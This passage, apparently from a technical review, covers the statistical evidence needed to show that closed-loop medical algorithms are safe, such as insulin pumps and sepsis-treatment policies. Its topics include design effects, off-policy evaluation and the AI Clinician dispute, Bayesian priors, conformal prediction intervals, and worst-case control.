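Monitoring patients for longer can't fully make up for having few of them, because measurements from the same patient are not independent. Twenty patients who wear a CGM for 14 days produce 280 patient-days and about 80,000 readings. Applying the rule of three to 80,000 readings would give a bound of roughly 1 in 27,000 per reading, which is meaningless because each reading closely resembles the one five minutes earlier. Days from one patient also resemble each other, since the patient's insulin sensitivity and eating habits persist.

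The within-patient correlation $\rho$ measures this resemblance. It is 0 if two days from one patient are no more alike than days from two different patients, and 1 if all of a patient's days are the same. With $m$ days per patient, the variance of the overall average is larger than it would be for independent days by the factor

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

Statisticians call this factor the design effect. Dividing the number of patient-days by it gives the equivalent number of independent days. For 14 days per patient and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is $1+13\times 0.3=4.9$, so the 280 patient-days are as informative as about 57 independent days.

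| Trial | Patient-days | Design effect at $\rho=0.3$ | Equivalent independent days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 patients, 14 days each | 280 | 4.9 | 57 |
| 20 patients, 365 days each | 7,300 | 110 | 66 |
| 40 patients, 7 days each | 280 | 2.8 | 100 |
| 280 patients, 1 day each | 280 | 1 | 280 |

Extending the trial from two weeks to a year adds the equivalent of only nine independent days, because each patient counts for at most $1/\rho$ independent days, here 3.3, however long the trial lasts. Doubling the number of patients and halving each patient's time in the trial nearly doubles the information for the same number of patient-days. Longer trials can still include an illness or a change of season that two weeks would miss.

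If none of the 280 days brings harm, the zero-event formula gives a daily bound of 1.1 percent if the days are independent and 5.1 percent if they count as only 57. The second figure is a rough guide, because the design effect describes the variance of an average and a rare harm may follow a different pattern. If the algorithm reliably harms a certain type of patient and never anyone else, the correlation is 1, the effective sample size is 20 and the bound is 14 percent. A trial without harm can't be used to estimate the correlation for harm because there are no events to compare, so the developer has to estimate it from something more common, such as time below 70 mg/dL.

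### Testing a policy on records of other treatment

Hospitals hold records of many thousands of patients, and using them endangers nobody. But clinicians, not the new algorithm, chose those patients' treatments. A policy here is a rule that assigns a treatment to each patient state. Off-policy evaluation estimates how patients would fare under one policy from records of patients treated under another.

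The simplest version keeps only the records in which clinicians happened to do what the new policy would have done. Suppose a patient's stay involves 20 decisions and clinicians agree with the policy at each one with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The share of records that follow the policy throughout is

$$0.8^{20}\approx 0.012$$

About 12 of 1,000 records remain. If no harm occurred in any of them, the upper bound on the harm rate would be 22 percent, compared with 0.3 percent for 1,000 patients treated by the policy without harm. The number of usable records depends heavily on the rate of agreement. About 358 records remain if the rate is 0.95 per decision, and fewer than one remains if it is 0.7.

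Importance sampling, the standard statistical method, gives each record a weight equal to the probability of its treatments under the new policy divided by their probability under the clinicians' policy. If the new policy allows only one treatment in each situation, a single recorded treatment that differs from its choice makes the weight zero. In the example, each matching record gets a weight of $1/0.8^{20}$, or about 87, to stand in for the many similar patients whose treatment differed from the policy's choices at least once.

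When the weights are unequal, a few records can dominate the result. The effective sample size accounts for this. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, calculate it from the weights $w_i$ as

$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Twelve records with equal weights have an effective sample size of 12. If one record has ten times the weight of each of the others, the effective sample size drops to about 4.

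Sun and Tang also use a common remedy, which is to evaluate a softened policy that follows its own recommendation 90 percent of the time and otherwise picks each treatment as often as clinicians did. A record with one disagreement then keeps a small weight. In the example, this would raise the effective sample size from about 12 to about 25. But the estimate describes the softened policy, which behaves differently from a device that always follows its own recommendation.

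### The dispute over the AI Clinician

Sepsis can lower blood pressure to dangerous levels. Physicians treat this with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by constricting blood vessels, but they disagree about how much of each to give and when. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues approached the problem with reinforcement learning, a method that searches for the policy with the highest expected reward. Their system, the AI Clinician, assigned each four-hour period of a patient's stay to one of 750 states and chose among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. The reward was +100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died. On records of 79,073 intensive care stays at 128 US hospitals, they estimated the value of the learned policy at 84.5 and that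 of the clinicians' treatment at 56.9. Mortality was also lowest among patients whose doses had matched the system's suggestions.

Earlier that year, three of the same researchers had helped to write a warning about such estimates, *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018). The team trained its own sepsis policy on similar data, also with 750 states and four-hour steps. Of the 3,855 patients in the test set, only 25 on average had a weight above zero under the learned policy. Their average stay was 3.7 four-hour periods instead of 13, because a short record contains fewer decisions on which the policy and the clinicians can differ. Even under a policy that always made the clinicians' most common choice, only 167 patients had a weight above zero.

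One of their estimators ranked a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors above all the others, including the clinicians' own. It gave weight only to records that matched the policy, which came from patients who received neither treatment, and most of those patients were not very sick. Gottesman and colleagues also examined the AI Clinician's second result, that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched its policy. They found the same pattern for random doses and for no treatment at all, which weakens that result. The pattern is another case of confounding by indication, since sicker patients receive larger doses.

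Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) criticized the AI Clinician in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. In most of the 500 models its developers built, giving no drugs scored higher than the clinicians' treatment, which Jeter and colleagues called counterintuitive. They argued that a policy can avoid a poor score by departing from clinicians in the hardest cases, since the deaths in those records then receive almost no weight. They also objected to the four-hour periods, because a patient's blood pressure can collapse and recover on vasopressors within one period. The record may then show normal pressure together with the drug, and a policy could learn from this to give vasopressors to patients who don't need them.

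Jeter and colleagues built their own version from the data of 5,366 patients who had received both treatments. They showed one patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for hours while their system suggested no treatment.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, who developed the AI Clinician, replied the same year in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). Like Gottesman and colleagues, they attributed the no-drug result to the selection of the healthiest patients. They denied that this bias favored the AI Clinician, which recommended more vasopressors than clinicians gave. They also objected that Jeter and colleagues had used a small part of the data and a different model, and had drawn conclusions from a single patient. They accepted that four-hour time steps were coarse, and stressed that the system was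 nowhere near ready for clinical use.

The reply is right that the rebuilt system cannot show what the original would do, but it is less convincing on the estimate itself. A preference for vasopressors rules out one form of selection, but the patients whose records matched the AI Clinician could still be unrepresentative in other ways. Komorowski and colleagues also reported that in 513 of the 750 states, clinicians had chosen the recommended action more than 5 percent of the time. Most recommendations therefore had some precedent, but 5 percent is a low threshold for a sequence of decisions. At that rate of agreement, three decisions in a row would match in one record out of 8,000.

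Later work has the same problem. *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium* describes a policy for dosing a sedative in intensive care. The policy's effective sample size was 3 out of 2,531 patients in the first dataset and 8 out of 274 in the second, which its developers consider too small to evaluate it with reasonable certainty. *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* warns, much as Jeter and colleagues did, that a policy of withholding treatment from critically ill patients would score misleadingly well.

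Shorter time steps address one of Jeter and colleagues' objections, but they make evaluation harder because each stay then contains more decisions. Sun and Tang compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours. Policies with one-hour and two-hour steps did best overall in one of their two training setups, but this ranking also comes from off-policy evaluation.

A larger effective sample would not remove confounding. *ABC’S of AI* discusses a 2025 study of when to start vasopressin, a vasopressor, in more than 14,000 patients. The study projected lower mortality if clinicians had followed the learned policy, with an odds ratio of 0.81 (95 percent interval 0.73 to 0.91). The interval accounts for chance but not for facts missing from the record, such as a physician's impression that a patient was getting worse. To explain the result away, a missing factor would only need to be linked to both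 the treatment and death by a risk ratio of about 1.46, which is the E-value for this odds ratio. Bedside judgment could plausibly have that much influence.

Records can still help a developer decide what to test. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, treats a good retrospective score as an early result that can identify promising treatments and rule out policies supported by too little data. He asks researchers to report the effective sample size, several estimators and a comparison with simple clinical rules. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* likewise treats most such outputs as hypotheses and argues for keeping a clinician in the loop. A closed-loop device has no clinician to reject a bad dose, so a retrospective score is far too little evidence that it is safe.

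### What the bounds assume

The zero-event formula assumes that patients are independent. If all 100 patients in a trial wear sensors from one production line, a fault in that line could affect them all. For faults of this kind, the trial has a sample of one production line, however many patients take part.

The formula also assumes that future patients come from the same population as those in the trial. The AI Clinician was trained on data from intensive care patients. According to *Beyond Prediction* (2025), researchers examined whether it could be used in emergency departments and found that fewer than 1 percent of patients there had complete data by the sixth hour, and 49 percent had received no treatment. Adding more intensive care patients would not make up for that difference. Conformal prediction, which uses past prediction errors to build intervals guaranteed to contain the true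 value at a chosen rate, needs a similar assumption.

A trial must also detect the harm it is meant to count. If patients sleep through half of their severe lows and nobody records those, 100 patients without a recorded event support an upper bound on the risk of about 6 percent instead of 3 percent.

### What prior knowledge can save

Nearly 3,000 patients is more than many developers can recruit, but developers usually have some relevant knowledge before the trial. They may know how an earlier version of the device performed, or how the drug acts in the body. With Bayesian statistics, they can express this knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution for the harm rate before the trial.

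One convenient family of priors is equivalent to having already observed a number of patients without harm. If the prior counts as $b$ such patients and the trial adds $n$ more, the probability that the harm rate exceeds $p$ is $(1-p)^{b+n}$. To be 95 percent sure that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, $b+n$ must be at least 2,995. If experience with the earlier version counts as 2,000 patients, the trial needs only 995 more.

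*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using priors based on existing knowledge. Priors meant to assume nothing can produce different estimates. After 15 patients without harm, the uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally likely at the start, gives an expected harm rate of 5.9 percent. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives 3.1 percent. The paper also warns that using an upper bound as the best estimate, though meant to be cautious, can lead to worse decisions. A hospital that used the 18 percent upper bound for a new device might keep an older one that harms 10 percent of its patients, even though the new device is probably safer.

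A prior justifies testing fewer patients only if it is right. Suppose a developer counts earlier experience as equivalent to 2,900 patients and tests the new version on only 95. If the true harm rate is 1 in 200, five times the target, there is a 62 percent chance that none of the 95 will be harmed and the developer will declare the target met. In a trial of 2,995 patients, the chance of seeing no harm would be less than one in a million. A simulated trial can also supply a prior, but if its virtual patients lack the trait that makes real patients vulnerable, simulating more of them will only make the developer more confident in the wrong answer.

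## Prediction intervals that keep a promised hit rate

An algorithm that predicts a glucose of 90 mg/dL in an hour should dose insulin more cautiously if such predictions are typically off by 40 mg/dL than if they are off by 5. Conformal prediction uses a predictor's past errors to put a margin around its next prediction, and guarantees how often the resulting interval will contain the true value, a rate statisticians call coverage. The guarantee requires no model of the body and no assumption about how the errors are distributed. It holds even for a bad predictor, but the intervals will be wide.

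### From past errors to a margin

Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, describe the simplest version, split conformal prediction. For a forecast of glucose an hour ahead, it works as follows:

1. Fit the predictor on one group of patients.
2. Apply it to $n$ other patients, the calibration patients, and record the size of one error for each, such as the gap between predicted and actual glucose at 10 p.m. on the first evening.
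3. Choose the tolerated miss rate $\alpha$, for example 5 percent. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one with rank $k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. This error is the margin $q$.
4. Give each new patient an interval from the prediction minus $q$ to the prediction plus $q$.

With 39 calibration patients and a 5 percent miss rate, $k$ is 38, so the margin is the second-largest error. If that error is 34 mg/dL, a forecast of 110 becomes an interval from 76 to 144.

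The proof uses only ranks. Add the new patient's error, which nobody knows yet, to the $n$ calibration errors. If the patients are exchangeable, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to $n+1$. It is no larger than $q$ exactly when its rank is $k$ or lower, so

$$P(\text{new error}\le q)=\frac{k}{n+1}=\frac{\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil}{n+1}\ge 1-\alpha$$

Ties between errors can only raise this probability. The calibration patients must not be among those used to train the predictor, because its errors on training patients are usually smaller than its errors on new patients.

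### Counting patients instead of readings

The proof fails if a developer treats each reading as a separate case, because readings from one patient are not independent. As an extreme example, suppose the predictor's error is always the same for any one patient but differs between patients. Ten patients produce about 40,000 CGM readings in two weeks. If the developer pools them, the 95 percent margin equals the error of the worst-predicted patient. A new patient's error exceeds that margin with probability 1 in 11, or 9.1 percent, almost twice the promised miss rate, and the interval then misses every reading from that patient.

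Lee and colleagues give each of $K$ calibration patients the same total weight, $1/(K+1)$, divided equally among that patient's readings. The remaining $1/(K+1)$ goes to an imaginary, infinitely large error that stands for the new patient. The margin is the smallest error at which the total weight, added up from the smallest error, reaches $1-\alpha$. Coverage for a reading from a new patient is then at least $1-\alpha$ and, if no errors are tied, at most $1-\alpha+2/(K+1)$.

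The method widens the interval. Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* that it in effect raises the percentile that sets the margin from $1-\alpha$ to $(1-\alpha)(K+1)/K$. With 20 patients ($K=20$), a 95 percent interval needs the 99.75th percentile of the weighted errors.

Lee and colleagues also assume that the readings within each patient are exchangeable, but glucose readings are ordered in time. Shuffling each patient's record makes the assumption true, but the guarantee then applies to a moment picked at random from the new patient's record, not to a specific time such as 3 a.m. tonight.

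A device that must be safe all night needs an interval that holds at every reading. One way is to guarantee each of the 96 readings in eight hours separately, with a miss rate of 0.05/96 for each, but this would require at least 1,919 calibration patients. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, describe treating a whole trajectory as one case instead. If each patient's score is the largest error of the night, 19 patients are enough for a 95 percent guarantee over the whole night, although the margin will be wider than for a single reading. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Prediction of Randomly-Timed Biomarker Trajectories with Conformal Bands* (2025) applies conformal bands to patients' brain volumes over time and reports coverage near its 90 percent target on test subjects.

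None of this uses what a device learns about its user in the first few days, but Mallick and colleagues have extended the method to do so. They use half of the new group's first observations to adapt the prediction, then calibrate it on the other half together with the older groups. The guarantee still holds, but it requires each group's observations to be independent draws from a fixed distribution, which successive glucose readings are not. Their real-data example uses incomes from a US census survey, so how well the method would work for a pump user is still unknown.

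### The 19-patient minimum

The rank $k$ cannot be higher than the number of calibration patients, so a 95 percent interval requires at least 19 patients and a 99 percent interval at least 99. With only 18 patients, $k$ for a 95 percent interval would be 19, but there are only 18 errors to rank, so the only valid margin is infinite.

Nineteen patients make the guarantee valid, but they do not make it reliable for a particular device. The 95 percent is an average over all the groups of calibration patients that the developer might have recruited. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that any one group gives some other coverage, which may be higher or lower. With 19 patients, the margin is the largest of the 19 errors. Coverage falls below 90 percent if all 19 happen to lie among the smallest 90 percent of errors in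 the population, and the probability of this is

$$0.9^{19}\approx 0.135$$

About one developer in seven would therefore sell a device whose 95 percent intervals miss more than 10 percent of the time, and none of them could tell from the calibration data. In general, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that, for independent patients, the coverage is at least as good as a draw from a beta distribution with parameters $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$ and $\alpha(n+1)$. This distribution has mean $1-\alpha$, and its spread shrinks as $n$ grows.

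| Calibration patients | Error used as the margin | Chance that a 95% interval covers less than 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | largest | 13.5% |
| 39 | second-largest | 8.8% |
| 99 | fifth-largest | 2.5% |
| 199 | tenth-largest | 0.4% |

According to *A Gentle Introduction*, 1,000 calibration cases are enough for most purposes. The standard deviation of the coverage is then 0.7 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for 19 cases. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) derives the exact distribution of coverage for a finite batch of future cases, which a developer can use to choose the calibration size in advance. A developer who can recruit only a few dozen patients can make a weaker promise. With 29 patients and the largest error as the margin, the developer can be 95 percent sure of at least 90 percent coverage, since $0.9^{29}$ is just under 0.05.

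### Average coverage and individual patients

The promised hit rate is also an average over new patients, so most of the misses can fall on a few of them. If the interval misses 1 percent of the time in nine patients out of ten and 41 percent of the time in the tenth, the overall miss rate is still the promised 5 percent.

In clinical data, prediction intervals can reach their promised hit rate on average but miss too often for some patients. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction via Bayesian Uncertainty Weighting for Hierarchical Healthcare Data* (2026) tested 95 percent intervals on hospital data. A standard conformal method gave every case an interval about 16 days wide. These intervals contained the true value for 96.2 to 99.7 percent of cases in the four easier fifths of the data, but for only 81.7 percent in the hardest fifth. Adjusting the width to each case's estimated uncertainty raised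 coverage in the hardest fifth to 90.9 percent. In Alzheimer's forecasts, *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) found that intervals covered too many of the well-predicted majority and too few patients in known high-risk groups, and the two errors canceled out in the average.

Ideally, each patient's interval would be right 95 percent of the time given everything the device can measure about that patient. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) cites proofs that any method that guarantees this for every possible distribution must produce intervals of infinite expected length whenever the measured features are continuous, so useful intervals with this guarantee require further assumptions.

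No two patients have exactly the same weight, age and glucose history, so for any patient we can imagine a group of people so similar to that patient, and so rare, that the calibration data almost certainly include none of them. Their glucose could respond to insulin in any way without affecting the data. A method that guarantees coverage for them too must therefore produce intervals that allow for every possible response. Since nothing identifies which patients belong to such a group, it must do this for everyone.

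Designers can avoid this result by making stronger assumptions, for example that similar patients respond similarly, or by offering a weaker guarantee. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) proposes a weaker guarantee, as does another method by Lee and colleagues, which limits the average of the squared miss rates to $\alpha^2$. With $\alpha$ at 5 percent, the intervals could miss every time for at most 1 patient in 400, compared with 1 in 20 under the ordinary guarantee. But the method needs several independent outcomes for the same measured features, and a glucose record has only one outcome for each moment.

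A more practical compromise is to guarantee coverage within a few named groups. Cairoli, Bortolussi and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios*, do this for autonomous vehicles by calibrating separately for each maneuver, because accurate predictions for common maneuvers can otherwise offset poor predictions for rare and dangerous ones. For insulin, this would mean separate margins for the hours after a bolus, for exercise and for sleep, each calibrated on its own 19 patients. The correction in *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* restored the promised coverage in most high-risk groups but failed in the rarest, which had too few calibration cases (fewer than 20), such as people who scored below 24 on a standard 30-point test of memory and thinking.

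### When new patients differ from the calibration patients

If a developer knows how the new patients differ, weighted conformal prediction can correct for it. Tibshirani and colleagues introduced the method in 2019. Let $w(x)$ be how many times more common patients with features $x$ are among the new patients than among the calibration patients. For a new patient with features $x$, the error of calibration patient $i$ gets the weight

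$$p_i=\frac{w(x_i)}{w(x)+\sum_j w(x_j)}$$

and the remaining weight goes to an infinite error, as before. The margin is again the smallest error at which the accumulated weight reaches $1-\alpha$.

Suppose a developer calibrated on 90 adults and 10 adolescents, and half of a clinic's patients are adolescents. An adolescent then has $w=0.5/0.1=5$ and an adult $w=0.5/0.9\approx 0.56$. For a new adolescent, the infinite error gets a weight of $5/105$, or 4.8 percent. Because this is just below 5 percent, the 95 percent interval is finite, but its margin is the largest of all 100 errors. With 9 adolescents among the 100, the weight would be 5.3 percent and the margin infinite. With no adolescents, the weights would be undefined. The calibration data must include every kind of patient the device will be used on, a condition that statisticians call overlap.

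The weights also cannot correct for a change in how the body or the sensor behaves. If a new production line makes sensors read too low, errors for the clinic's adolescents will differ from those for adolescents in the calibration data, so reweighting by age will not help.

For changes of any kind, there is a limit on how much coverage can be lost. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. "The error is no larger than the margin" is such an event. If the errors of calibration patients follow distribution $P$ and those of new patients follow $Q$, then

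$$\text{coverage}\ge 1-\alpha-d_{TV}(P,Q)$$

If one new user in ten has a faulty sensor and the others are like the calibration patients, the distance is at most 0.1, and a 95 percent interval still contains the true value at least 85 percent of the time on average. In 2022 Barber and colleagues published a more general version that lets the designer give more weight to the calibration cases most like the new one. In practice the distance is hard to know. Estimating it requires prediction errors from the new patients, and with enough of those a developer could recalibrate instead.

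### Adjusting the interval during use

A device that measures glucose every five minutes soon finds out whether its last interval was right. Adaptive conformal inference uses this feedback. Gibbs and Candès introduced it in 2021, as *Conformal Prediction Intervals with Tail-Specific Guarantees* (2026) recounts, for data that are not exchangeable. It replaces the fixed miss rate with a working rate $\alpha_t$ that changes after each reading:

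$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t)$$

Here $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the interval missed and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is the step size. With a target miss rate of 5 percent and a step size of 0.01, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.0095, which widens the next interval. A hit raises the working rate by 0.0005, so it takes 19 hits to offset one miss.

The working rate cannot drift far. Once it falls to zero or below, the interval becomes infinite and cannot miss, so the rate rises again. Once it reaches 1, the interval is empty and always misses, so the rate falls. It therefore stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. Adding up the updates over $T$ readings gives a bound on the gap between the actual and the promised miss rate:

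$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t-\alpha\right|\le\frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{\gamma T}$$

If the working rate starts at 5 percent, the right-hand side is $96/T$. After one day of five-minute readings ($T=288$), the bound is 33 percentage points, which makes it useless on a new user's first day. After thirty days it is 1.1 points. A step size of 0.1 would reduce the one-day bound to 3.6 points, but a single miss would then push the working rate below zero and make the interval infinite for at least the next 45 minutes. Later variants combine several step sizes so the designer does not have to choose one.

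The bound holds for any patient and any sequence of events, because its proof does not assume exchangeability. But it limits only the total number of misses, not their timing. A 5 percent miss rate allows about 14 misses a day, or 72 minutes, and they could all fall in the hours after dinner. This is a realistic worry, since Namazi and Shakeri found that forecasters most often failed to warn of lows that followed a bolus. The correction also comes late, because the device can check an hour-ahead forecast only after an hour, by which time it has made 12 more.

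### Coverage measured in patients

Several recent studies have tested such intervals on patients left out of training and calibration. Lops, Racanelli and colleagues, in *Risk-Aware Multi-Horizon Glucose Prediction for Type 2 Diabetes*, used glucose records from 100 people. They trained a neural network on 60 percent of the patients, calibrated it on 20 percent and tested it on the remaining 20 percent. At a 90 percent target, coverage was 89.9 percent for forecasts 30 minutes ahead and 90.5 percent for both 60 and 120 minutes. The average interval widths were 41, 62 and 92 mg/dL, respectively.

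These figures are close to the target, but they do not show that the guarantee holds for a new patient. Lops and colleagues calibrated on 26,945 overlapping stretches of data as if each were a separate case, although the stretches came from only about 20 people. If they had counted patients instead, they would have needed the 94.5th percentile of the weighted errors, which would have made the intervals somewhat wider. They also pooled all test readings to report coverage, which could hide a patient whose intervals were mostly wrong.

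Maqsood, Sarwar and colleagues, in *Trustworthy Glucose Forecasting with Physiology-Constrained Neural Dynamics*, report coverage of 90.5 to 91.5 percent at the same target, with intervals only 18 to 20 mg/dL wide. They tested on four people from one type 1 diabetes dataset and two at a time from another. The second dataset had only eight people available for training and calibration combined, but a 90 percent guarantee that treats each patient as one data point needs at least nine for calibration alone. They acknowledge that successive glucose readings break the exchangeability assumption and present their coverage as an empirical result.

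Their accuracy also needs independent confirmation, because it is surprising that a small module that adjusts the finished forecast would remove most of the error. The full system's average error was between 3.0 and 3.9 mg/dL. Without the module, the error in the second dataset was 13.5 mg/dL at 30 minutes.

Studies outside diabetes have had mixed results. *Degrees of uncertainty* describes intervals for core body temperature, estimated without an internal probe in people exposed to extreme environments. At a 90 percent target, they covered 94.75 percent of the values, while the intervals of an earlier method, ECTemp, covered only 14.78 percent. *PRESCCO* (2026) compared methods on clinical scores of people with Huntington's disease, also at a 90 percent target. Split conformal prediction came close to the target in eight of twelve sets of intervals and covered about 88 percent in the other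 four. The jackknife+, a variant that reuses all patients for both fitting and calibration, covered only about 75 percent on one score, although its theoretical guarantee is at least 80 percent. This result is consistent with the theory because the guarantee is an average over many studies, but it shows that coverage in a developer's single study can fall below the guaranteed level.

Measured coverage is also uncertain, and how uncertain again depends on the number of patients. *Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records* (2026), on classifying Parkinson-like disorders, used 10,302 test records from 3,434 people. To estimate how much its results might vary by chance, it resampled people at random 2,000 times, keeping each person's records together. The same procedure would probably give wide ranges for glucose studies with 20 or fewer test patients.

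### From an interval to a dose

The simplest use of an interval is to trigger a warning. Lops and colleagues issue an alert if the lower end of any forecast interval is below 70 mg/dL. This detected 93 percent of lows, compared with 28 percent for alerts based on the forecast alone. But an interval 92 mg/dL wide extends 46 mg/dL below the forecast, so even a healthy two-hour forecast of 110 mg/dL triggers an alert. The strictest settings produced more than 90 alarms a day, nearly one for each of the 96 readings in a day of 15-minute data. Tolerating more misses reduced the number to between 21 and 31, which few people would accept. The study also reports that only 4.5 percent of forecasts led to a false low-glucose alert at the 90 percent setting, or about four a day. This is hard to reconcile with such high alarm counts when the test data contain only 48 lows.

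In a closed loop, the algorithm can compare possible doses. Suppose it forecasts glucose of 118 mg/dL in an hour without a correction dose, 105 with half a unit and 92 with one unit, and the margin is 31. The lower ends are 87, 74 and 61, so it rejects the full unit and may give half. *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (2025) describes a controller that puts every insulin dose through a similar conformal check, making the interval part of a shield. Maqsood and colleagues' system instead does not rely on a forecast if its interval extends below 70 or is unusually wide, which was the case for 5 to 6 percent of forecasts.

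Using the interval to choose the dose undermines the guarantee, partly because of selection. An algorithm that compares many doses and picks the largest one that appears safe will tend to pick doses whose forecasts happen to be too high. An interval that misses 5 percent of the time for a dose chosen in advance may therefore miss more often for a dose chosen because of its interval.

The other problem is that the controller changes the data. The calibration errors come from patients treated by some earlier method, and the new controller gives different doses in the same situations. A forecaster that wrongly predicts that insulin raises glucose, as several did in Namazi and Shakeri's simulations, can still keep its promised hit rate as long as doses follow the old pattern. Once the doses change, its calibrated margin offers no protection, because the calibration data don't contain the new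 kind of error.

A developer can restore exchangeability by freezing the complete controller, including its margin, running it on new patients and treating each patient's whole run as one case. Geng and colleagues take a similar approach with a simulated car and a small racing car. They collect runs under a fixed controller, bound its perception errors over each whole run, and then compute every state the vehicle could reach if the errors stay within those bounds. In medicine, the first runs would have to use a margin that nobody has yet validated for this controller. If the results lead the developer to change the margin, the controller will dose differently, the patients' glucose will follow different paths, and the calibration will have to start again.

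Updating the margin during use avoids this restart. *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (2026) does this for controllers in general, because a system that changes over time easily violates exchangeability. But the margin widens only after a miss, which in insulin delivery may already have caused an overdose.

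## Worst-case control from known limits of physiology

Worst-case control derives its safety margin from physiology rather than from prediction errors on past patients, as conformal methods do. A designer may not know a new patient's insulin sensitivity but may still know limits that nearly all patients fall within. The designer therefore replaces each unknown parameter with a range, sets a maximum rate at which food can add glucose, and looks for a controller that is safe for every combination of values within these limits.

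Combinations of parameter errors matter, as patient A shows. A's glucose is 110 mg/dL at rest and settles at 81 mg/dL after a meal if insulin action stays constant. Suppose A's glucose effectiveness and insulin action could each be off by 30 percent in the dangerous direction.

| Glucose effectiveness (per minute) | Insulin action (per minute) | Glucose settles at (mg/dL) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.028 | 0.010 | 81 |
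| 0.0196 | 0.010 | 73 |
| 0.028 | 0.013 | 75 |
| 0.0196 | 0.013 | 66 |

Either error alone leaves A above 70, but both together cause hypoglycemia. Four cases are easy to check, but over several days, with meals of any size at any time, there are infinitely many, and simulation can only sample them.

### Reachable sets and robust predictive control

A reachable set contains every state the patient could be in at a given time, over all the allowed parameters and meals. Software starts from the possible initial states, encloses all the states that could follow a moment later in a slightly larger set, and repeats this to the end of the period. If no enclosure touches the dangerous region, the controller is safe in every case covered. If one touches it, the controller may still be safe, because the enclosures also contain states that no patient would reach.

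*Formal Verification of a Multi-Basal Insulin Infusion Control Model* (Chen, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan, 2017) uses a detailed patient model to examine a controller that switches between preset insulin rates. The Bergman model is small enough to be a test problem for verification software, and RWTH Aachen's *glycemic control* pairs it with three dosing strategies. *Automated Synthesis of Safe and Robust PID Controllers for Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2017) goes further by using reachability to choose a controller's settings and to find the largest meal disturbance it can handle safely. The paper sets the safe range at 4 to 16 mmol/L (72 to 288 mg/dL) because some high glucose after a meal is unavoidable.

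These calculations cover a fixed period. To cover all future time, a designer can look for a robust control invariant set. *Self-Triggered Control in Artificial Pancreas* (2024) defines this as a set of states from which some permitted insulin dose keeps the next state in the set, whatever the meal. A patient with normal glucose can be outside every such set if so much insulin is already on its way that even a dose of zero will not prevent low glucose. Some models need correction before this kind of analysis makes sense. For example, *Description of the Positively Invariant Sets* first derives conditions that stop its diabetes model from producing negative glucose.

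To choose each dose, robust predictive control evaluates possible plans against the worst meals and exercise in a given set, then picks the plan whose worst result is least bad. Ordinary model predictive control compares plans on only one predicted future. In *Data-Driven Robust Control for Type 1 Diabetes Under Meal and Exercise Uncertainties*, Paoletti, Liu and colleagues (2017) learned these sets of meals and exercise from data so that users would not have to announce meals. For one experiment, they grouped 8,611 participants in a US health survey by their habits and used one group's meals.

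Their guarantee is probabilistic. With that experiment's settings, there is at least 80 percent confidence that the actual cost stays within the calculated worst case at least 80 percent of the time. The cost measures distance from the glucose target and changes in dose, so the guarantee does not directly limit hypoglycemia. The guarantee also covers only uncertainty about the patient's behavior, because the controller knew the simulated patient's physiology exactly.

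In a simulation with large, irregular meals, the robust controller kept glucose between 70 and 200 mg/dL 87.6 percent of the time, compared with 80.6 percent for a version that assumed no meals. But glucose was below 70 for about twice as long (3.1 percent of the time against 1.6), probably because a controller that prepares for a large meal gives too much insulin when the meal is small or late. When meals fell outside the learned sets, glucose often went too high.

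### Three stages from glucose to pump

The controller in Singh and colleagues' method, Glycemic Safety Tube Control, is a short chain of formulas that needs neither enclosures nor a search over plans. The tube is the glucose range from 70 to 180 mg/dL. The method builds on prescribed performance control, which keeps an error within bounds that the designer chooses in advance. *Prescribed Performance Control of Unknown Euler-Lagrange Systems Under Input Constraints* (2025) adapted that approach to mechanical systems whose inputs are limited. Singh and colleagues had to derive new formulas and conditions because an insulin pump can only add insulin, whereas a motor can usually push in both directions.

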